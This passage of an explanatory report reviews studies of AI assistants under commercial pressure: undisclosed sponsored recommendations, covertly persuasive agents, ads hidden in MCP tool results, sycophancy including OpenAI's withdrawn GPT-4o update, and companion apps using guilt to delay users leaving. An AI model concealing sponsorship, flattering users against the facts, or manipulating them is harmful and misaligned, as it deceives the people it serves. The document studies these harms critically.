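In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices or schedules, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

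Wu and colleagues counted omissions and called them concealment, but an omission may not be deliberate. Whether the model is at fault for following the site's instruction is also debatable. A human travel agent would probably promote the company's partner airlines if the boss asked, and most customers would expect that. The case against the models is stronger when the recommendation costs the user hundreds of dollars and she doesn't know it was paid for, and stronger still when the product is harmful. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user needed money, GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time.

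Telling the models to put the customer first didn't reliably stop them from recommending the sponsored flight. Most recommended it less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The figures are therefore a poor guide to assistants on sale today, but they are a reason to test each model before it carries ads.

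### The replication

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model has to read and classify each reply. Three different judge models gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies from open-weight models. The first attempt gave 4.7% because the judge had used up its text limit on reasoning before giving a verdict. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the broad finding that many models go along with a sponsor still holds.

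Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% barely changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points. The model's recommendations depended much more on whether the user could afford the flight than on how much the site would earn.

Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The keyword search used for this count also picks up replies that warn against such loans. The researchers estimated this error rate at below 2% after reading 30 replies, but a sample of 30 can't rule out a rate of around 10%, even if they found no errors.

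### What a shopper can type

Maier and colleagues also tested four short sentences that a user could add to her request. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user adds, in short | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
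| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers credit the comparison table, but the last request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone is enough to rule out a sponsored flight that costs twice as much, and it worked nearly as well without a table. To find out what the table adds, they would need to ask for one without telling the model how to choose.

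These requests will also help less when the best option isn't simply the cheapest. A traveler who wants a quiet hotel can ask for a table, but the assistant still decides what to put in the noise column. In the test, the user's message listed all the flights. In an ordinary conversation the assistant finds the options, so the user could get a table of three sponsored hotels and not learn that a better one exists.

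Users also have to know about the trick. Maier and colleagues want schools to teach it, and they expect price-comparison sites to keep sponsored prices in check. They acknowledge that neither would do much for someone who needs a loan tonight, and for that case they rely on developers to train models to refuse.

### Steering people towards worse products

Because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, their experiment can't show whether an assistant could talk people into something bad for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this by giving 233 people hypothetical problems involving either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent and rated them again.

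One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal and a set of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

| | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
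| Moved to the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

(The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for purchases: 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal.)

The tactics did not increase the share of people who moved to a harmful option. A company that wanted to steer people would not need a psychologist to write its prompts, because a capable model can work out how to persuade once it has a goal. Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase problems, 86.8% found the agent with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the helpful agent.

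Nobody lost money in this experiment, and people may be more careful when spending their own. Even with the helpful agent, which had no hidden goal, more than a quarter of people moved to a harmful purchase. Manipulation added about 33 percentage points to that figure. Persuasion added a similar 34 points in the book experiment, but the two designs are too different to draw much from the similarity.

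### Promotion aimed at agents

When an agent shops for a user, an advertiser has to influence the model. Much of this advertising would pass through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools such as a hotel search. The results a tool returns to the model can include ads that the user never sees directly.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly reachable tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising in only 579, or 0.57%. The researchers could not examine another 159,724 servers that require a login. They also did not know how many people use each server, and a single popular shopping tool could carry more ads than hundreds of obscure ones. The study identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents or chat apps, so plenty of companies expect the market to grow.

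Most of the ads whose type could be identified were affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator if the user buys the product. Such a link may not affect the recommendation, since an operator can attach one to a product it would have listed anyway. But the set of ads differed substantially when users asked to buy something rather than just asking about it.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links had hidden destinations. Because the model writes the final answer, it can leave out the label even when an ad has one.

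Labels seem to affect agents more than they affected the book buyers. In the mock store run by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied whom the agent worked for. According to Pouryousef and colleagues' summary, the penalty for a sponsored label weakened when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform. The same model may therefore treat the same ad differently depending on who set up the agent, and a traveler using a booking site's agent can't see that part of the prompt.

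*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that a model's choice of product in any of these tests doesn't measure how well off the user ends up. An agent that avoids sponsored hotels, for example, could miss the best one.

A higher paid position may also influence agents less than people. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents look at more listings than human shoppers do, and that a low rank counts less against a listing. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less. A company that runs its agents on a low reasoning setting to save money may therefore make the top spot more valuable to advertisers.

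### Why eight weeks of political persuasion did so little

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that a company could gradually talk its users into almost anything, despite what the results on shopping suggest. The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

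In the first group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified assistant, but the third also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the shifts were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

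Velez and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to a lack of opportunities. People rarely discuss anything related to basic income with an assistant, and an assistant that keeps raising the subject will make them suspicious. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

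Lack of exposure can't fully explain the covert assistant's smaller effect. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% of people who saw one, those people shifted by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert assistant made its case in passing, at most once in a conversation, while the open one spent a whole conversation on it. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

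Another part of their study suggests that covert slant can change opinions when the subject does come up. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly portrayed it favorably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Shopping gives an assistant an opportunity to persuade people that politics doesn't. A traveler who asks for a hotel has already raised the subject, so an assistant that talks about hotels is only answering her. She may also have no opinion about the three hotels on the list, whereas Velez and colleagues' assistant had to argue against a position that most participants already held. The shopping assistant also has to influence her only until she books, perhaps two minutes later, while a political campaign needs the effect to last until election day.

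Velez and colleagues conclude that a company seeking real political influence would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. That is less reassuring for shopping, where concealed persuasion still led 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book. But shoppers sometimes learn from the result. Someone who stays in a noisy hotel will trust the next recommendation less, while someone with a new opinion about basic income may never find out whether it was right. Neither experiment covered repeated purchases, so it is unclear how quickly bad recommendations would weaken an assistant's influence.

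### Disclosure law and the label result

The main legal protection against hidden promotion is disclosure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive advertising, and the commission requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous. According to Wu and colleagues, the commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payments. Having an assistant rank a hotel first because the hotel paid, without disclosing the payment, could therefore be illegal even if everything the assistant says about the hotel is true.

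In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, say on whose behalf it appears and explain why the user is seeing it. Lawmakers defined online platforms with services such as social networks and marketplaces in mind, so the article may not cover every assistant.

Both sets of rules suit an ad in its own box, where the label and the promotion appear together. Salvi and colleagues' experiment tested labels when the two were separate. Participants in the labeled group got an advance warning and saw "Sponsored" beside the promoted books, yet 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of the unlabeled group. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, so labels may have some effect. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison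 less reliable than one within a single experiment.

Disclosure exists to let people judge a recommendation for themselves, and someone who knows that a book is sponsored may reasonably want it anyway, so a high rate of sponsored choices doesn't by itself mean that the label failed. The detection score is more troubling, at only 35.1% with the label clearly visible. It may understate what people knew, though, because some probably saw the label but didn't think of an openly marked promotion as bias.

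The debriefing is better evidence that the label left something out. When people in the labeled group learned how the assistant had worked, the share keeping their book fell by 5.0 points, just as in the unlabeled groups. They already knew which books were sponsored, but it seems they hadn't known that the assistant had been arguing for those books. Labeling one book also doesn't reveal that the assistant had a commercial purpose in casting doubt on the other four, and casting doubt was among its most effective tactics.

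Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could go beyond labels and require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, let independent auditors inspect system prompts, or restrict particular techniques. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers is a voluntary version of the first measure. An audit would make such a promise easier to trust, though reading the system prompt wouldn't be enough if the bias came from training.

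Agents make disclosure harder because a label can comply with a rule without a person ever seeing it. Sally Hubbard argues, in a report described in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second option depends on people acting on a disclosure, and the book experiment gives little reason to expect that they will.

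As a remedy, Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item in a tool's results carry a standard note stating who the advertiser is, why the item was selected and where the link leads. The user's app would display this note regardless of what the model wrote. Tool operators place at least half of these ads themselves, so an agreement among the advertising networks would reach only a few of the tools. The requirement would therefore have to be part of MCP.

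## How products are designed to bring users back

Advertising and subscriptions earn the most when people keep returning, whereas an assistant can sell someone a book in one conversation. Return visits are also easier to measure than the quality of advice. If a traveler follows the assistant's advice and ends up sleeping badly above a nightclub, the company won't know unless she tells it. But it knows whether she pressed the thumbs-up button, which of two replies she preferred and whether she opened the app again the next day. Companies train and choose models partly by such measures, so the measures affect how the assistant behaves.

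### From ratings to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works. In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the system scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure correctness and another whether users like the reply. In simplified form,

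reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × user approval

where w is the weight that developers give to approval. Suppose the traveler has fallen in love with a hotel above a bar and asks what the assistant thinks. A candid reply that mentions the noise scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A reply that praises her taste scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Nobody told the model to flatter her, but it will learn to do so once w passes about 0.43.

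Usage can affect the product after training. Before launching a new version, OpenAI gives it to a small group of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. A version that people enjoy has an advantage in this comparison even if its training didn't reward enjoyment.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, it happened like this:

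1. Developers combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.
2. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The users who tried it in the small comparison seemed to like it.
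3. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good numbers, and it went with the numbers.
4. The update reached all users by April 25. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.
5. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

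OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also didn't say it had trained the model to increase return visits. The case is still good evidence that popularity in a short test can hide a serious fault, because the company had a strong incentive to blame something else.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not when they never recognize it. For example, a traveler who is told her plan is excellent may stay satisfied for years if she never learns of a better one.

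### How much current models flatter

Models still give in to users, though how often depends heavily on the test. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had another AI model play a user who was confidently wrong and never conceded. This simulated user argued with each assistant for up to 25 turns, starting from either a false factual claim or a stereotype. The table shows how often each assistant ended up asserting the user's view as its own.

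| | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the right answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. The figures are not everyday rates, because few people will argue for 25 turns that traffic lights detect cars by weight. For some models, the researchers could read the written reasoning. In 50% to 89% of the replies they analyzed in which such a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position.

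*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, found that Gemini 3 Flash reversed its position only 5.3% of the time, the lowest rate of 17 models. A different Gemini model did worst in Tang and colleagues' test, but the gap still suggests that companies shouldn't be ranked by a single test.

There is also no clear trend in sycophancy across model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48 over three generations of Gemini. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralizing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off across eight models. The models gave in to the user under sustained pressure, and became cold when told to prioritize accuracy.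 The researchers deliberately chose hard scenarios, so this too is a test of weak points rather than ordinary use.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, but 11 AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

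The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

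On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point higher. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling them that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no clear difference to how much it swayed them.

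Every comparison was between approval and disapproval, with no neutral chatbot in between. The 13% may therefore reflect how much people dislike being condemned as much as how much they enjoy flattery. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault either, so some people may have been right to feel justified, and the disapproving chatbot may have been the one that misled them. (Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval.)

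Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added the missing comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, one of three sets of instructions or none. They measured its behavior on standard tests, then had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and another 198 use it for feedback on emails.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct answers under pressure |
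|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The remaining version used milder flattery. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of their emails was about the same with every version. With around 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone undetected.

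### Evidence against the feedback loop

Cheng and colleagues argue that because users prefer flattery, companies have little reason to reduce it, and training on users' ratings will produce more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give reasons to doubt both that flattery will increase and that it does harm. In their study, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot.

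The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

A slanted adviser can still be informative if people know about the slant. Suppose an assistant adds two points to its rating of any hotel a traveler already likes. If she knows this, she can subtract them. She also learns about street noise if the assistant mentions it, even in warm terms. This reasoning fails for someone who doesn't expect flattery or gets more of it than she is used to. When researchers made the chatbot more flattering, it no longer brought people closer together than deciding alone did.

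People also found the extra flattery less useful and enjoyable, and were slightly less inclined to use that chatbot again. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

These results fit with Naveed and Fain's. Users seem to rate an assistant lower for being blunt, but not higher for flattering them more than ordinary assistants do. If so, ratings give a company little reason to make its assistant more flattering or to remove the flattery it has. However, the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were mostly about money and policy. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant hears only one side and has few facts to offer, so its reply may contain little besides approval.

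### Appeals at the moment of leaving

Products can also be designed to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners. They noticed that many users say goodbye before closing the app, especially after long conversations. The goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before they leave.

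The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user's exit.

| App | Goodbyes met with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
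| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that revenue drives these appeals, but it is only one app. The audit also can't show that anyone designed the replies. A model playing a jealous boyfriend may beg the user to stay because jealous boyfriends in fiction do, though a company that tracks usage has little reason to stop it.

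De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
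|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer. The hint of one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, but the ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral one. The hint kept people in the app for 82 more seconds.

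Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the messages that followed other appeals, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

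The last column suggests that the risk to a company's reputation does little to protect users. People said they would abandon an app that was needy or threatening, but the hint, which held them longest, didn't detectably make them more likely to say so. The experiments didn't follow anyone to the next day, so they show that appeals delay an exit but not that they bring people back. They also tested companions rather than general assistants. ChatGPT may end an answer about hotels by offering to look for restaurants, which also keeps the conversation going, but a traveler may well want that.

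### What makes it hard to leave

A person may stay with an assistant because switching takes too much work. She gains from moving to a better one only if

monthly benefit of the rival × months she will use it > switching cost

After a year, the traveler's assistant has stored the facts that she sleeps lightly and that her sister, who often comes along, uses a wheelchair. It can also read her calendar and email. Suppose it would take her three hours to give a rival assistant the same information and reconnect her accounts. If she values her time at $36 an hour, switching costs her $108. If the rival is worth $5 a month more to her, she needs almost 22 months to come out ahead, so her current assistant can get somewhat worse without losing her.

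Several things can discourage a user from switching to another assistant. Stored memory spares her from repeating herself, and her old conversations may contain plans she wants to look up again. Connecting her accounts to a new assistant takes time and raises new privacy questions. Habit is harder to measure, but it may be the easiest to change. In Allcott and colleagues' search experiment, many people who stayed with Bing said they had got used to it within two weeks.

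Memory is hard to judge because it both helps users and makes it harder for them to switch assistants. An assistant that remembers that a traveler uses a wheelchair gives better advice, which the traveler could lose by switching. OpenAI has also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

Export and import tools reduce some of the work of switching. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic lets people import their history by asking their old assistant to write out what it remembers and pasting the result into Claude. If these tools cut the traveler's three hours to thirty minutes, the move would cost her $18 and pay off in under four months.

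But transfer tools help only people who think of leaving. A file of old chats is useful only if the rival can read it, a summary can leave things out, and account connections don't move with either. European Union data protection law gives people the right to move their data from one service to another. This right covers data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. The right would cover the traveler's statement that she sleeps lightly, but it might not cover a profile that the assistant built from the hotels she rejected.

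### Lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that these eight states allege OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. The states also accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws in a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

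These are allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged only that its April 2025 update was sycophantic, that users' ratings probably contributed, and that it released the update despite its testers' doubts. It has not acknowledged making ChatGPT agreeable to exploit people. The experiments described above don't settle whether the allegations are true, because they measure average effects on volunteers and can't establish what caused a particular person's death or delusion.

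OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The eight states suing OpenAI have reason to continue, since Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before they sued (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

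### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long session. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break, every three hours. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

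Neither law does much about the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. A notice after three hours comes too late to help someone who tries to leave after fifteen minutes. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

People's history with a companion can also outlast the company that holds it. If that company failed and sold its app, someone who had confided in a character for sympathy might find that the conversation now belonged to a buyer she had never heard of.

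### Whether people return because it helps

The companies say they aren't trying to maximize the time people spend with their assistants. In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day. Companies also cap how many messages people can send, though mainly because generating answers costs money.

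OpenAI's statement also said that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return because it was useful, as the traveler does because her first hotel was fine. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. Those who used AI every week found the conversations more useful than others did, and they weren't more easily misled by flattery.

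Users may return to a product often because it is useful, because it flatters them or because it is hard to leave. A company could tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time for a random half of its users.

| Change | If people return because it is useful | If the design keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flattery or appeals to stay | They return about as often | They return less, but their decisions are no worse |
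| Explain a feature and let people switch it off | Most keep it on | Many switch it off |
| Move their memory and accounts to a rival for them | Most stay | Many leave |

The company would also have to find out whether the hotel suited the traveler, how many messages she needed to find it, and whether she was still glad a month later that she had asked. Without this information, it couldn't tell whether visits dropped because a trick had stopped working or because people had lost something they valued.

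Outside researchers can run such tests on chatbots they build themselves, but not on ChatGPT's users. Regulators can demand some of the companies' records. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companion chatbots for harm.

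## What happens to skill and judgment with repeated use

A year after her Lisbon trip, the traveler no longer opens booking sites. She may not need to, or she may have become worse at finding a hotel herself, and her visits to the assistant would look the same either way.

### What dependence can mean

People use the word "dependence" for several conditions that can occur separately.

| What changes | What it would look like for the traveler | What kind of study can show it |
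|---|---|---|
| Performance | Without the assistant, she picks worse hotels than she would have if she had never used it | Give AI to a random half of a group, take it away and test everyone |
| Willingness to try | She could compare ten hotels but gives up after two | The same experiment, with the option to quit a task people are able to do |
| Emotional or habitual need | She feels anxious without the assistant or can't stop opening it | Follow people for weeks and, ideally, vary at random how much they use it |

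People can do worse than others on a test without having lost any skill. If one group practices for an hour while another lets AI do the work, the first group will probably score higher, even if the AI users are as good as when they started. Researchers also need to test people beforehand to tell a lost skill from one that never formed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Usage logs record how millions of people use AI, but not what they could do without it. Neither kind of data can settle whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, so the paper doesn't claim that it is.

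### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 or 12 problems. It already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

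People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The table shows how they did on the last three problems.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

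The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is probably an overestimate. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

So roughly a quarter of the remaining AI group were people the rule would have removed if they had been working alone. If these people could solve almost none of the final problems under any conditions, the exclusions could explain the whole gap.

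Experiment 2 fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people who solved none of them. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants (12% and 13%). The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI was removed from the other group. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3-point difference in skipping could easily be.

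The reading experiment provides the better evidence on willingness because the difference in skipping was statistically reliable. But its final sample had only 168 people, and any answer given within five seconds counted as a skip.

In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
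| Mostly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The harm seems to fall on people who asked for answers, since those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't randomized. The people who ignored it scored 12 points above the control group, which the assistant can hardly have caused. They were probably already better at fractions, or more interested in them, in ways that three easy problems couldn't reveal. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have done poorly partly because they started out weaker at fractions or less interested in them.

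Missed practice is the most likely reason for the lower scores. The control group worked through 11 problems by hand, while many people with AI did not. A short session is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions.

Skipping needs another explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels slower. They also suggest that people who never work through a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a tool they had just been using, and there was no penalty for skipping. The test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether either effect would have lasted even a few hours.

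### Learning at school and on the job

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023. One group practiced with textbooks and notes, another used a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a tutor version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of full solutions.

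When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had used only books. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm. Because the researchers assigned the versions, their results are much better evidence than Liu and colleagues' hints comparison that the way an assistant helps affects what people learn. They also show that a developer can reduce this harm without removing the assistant.

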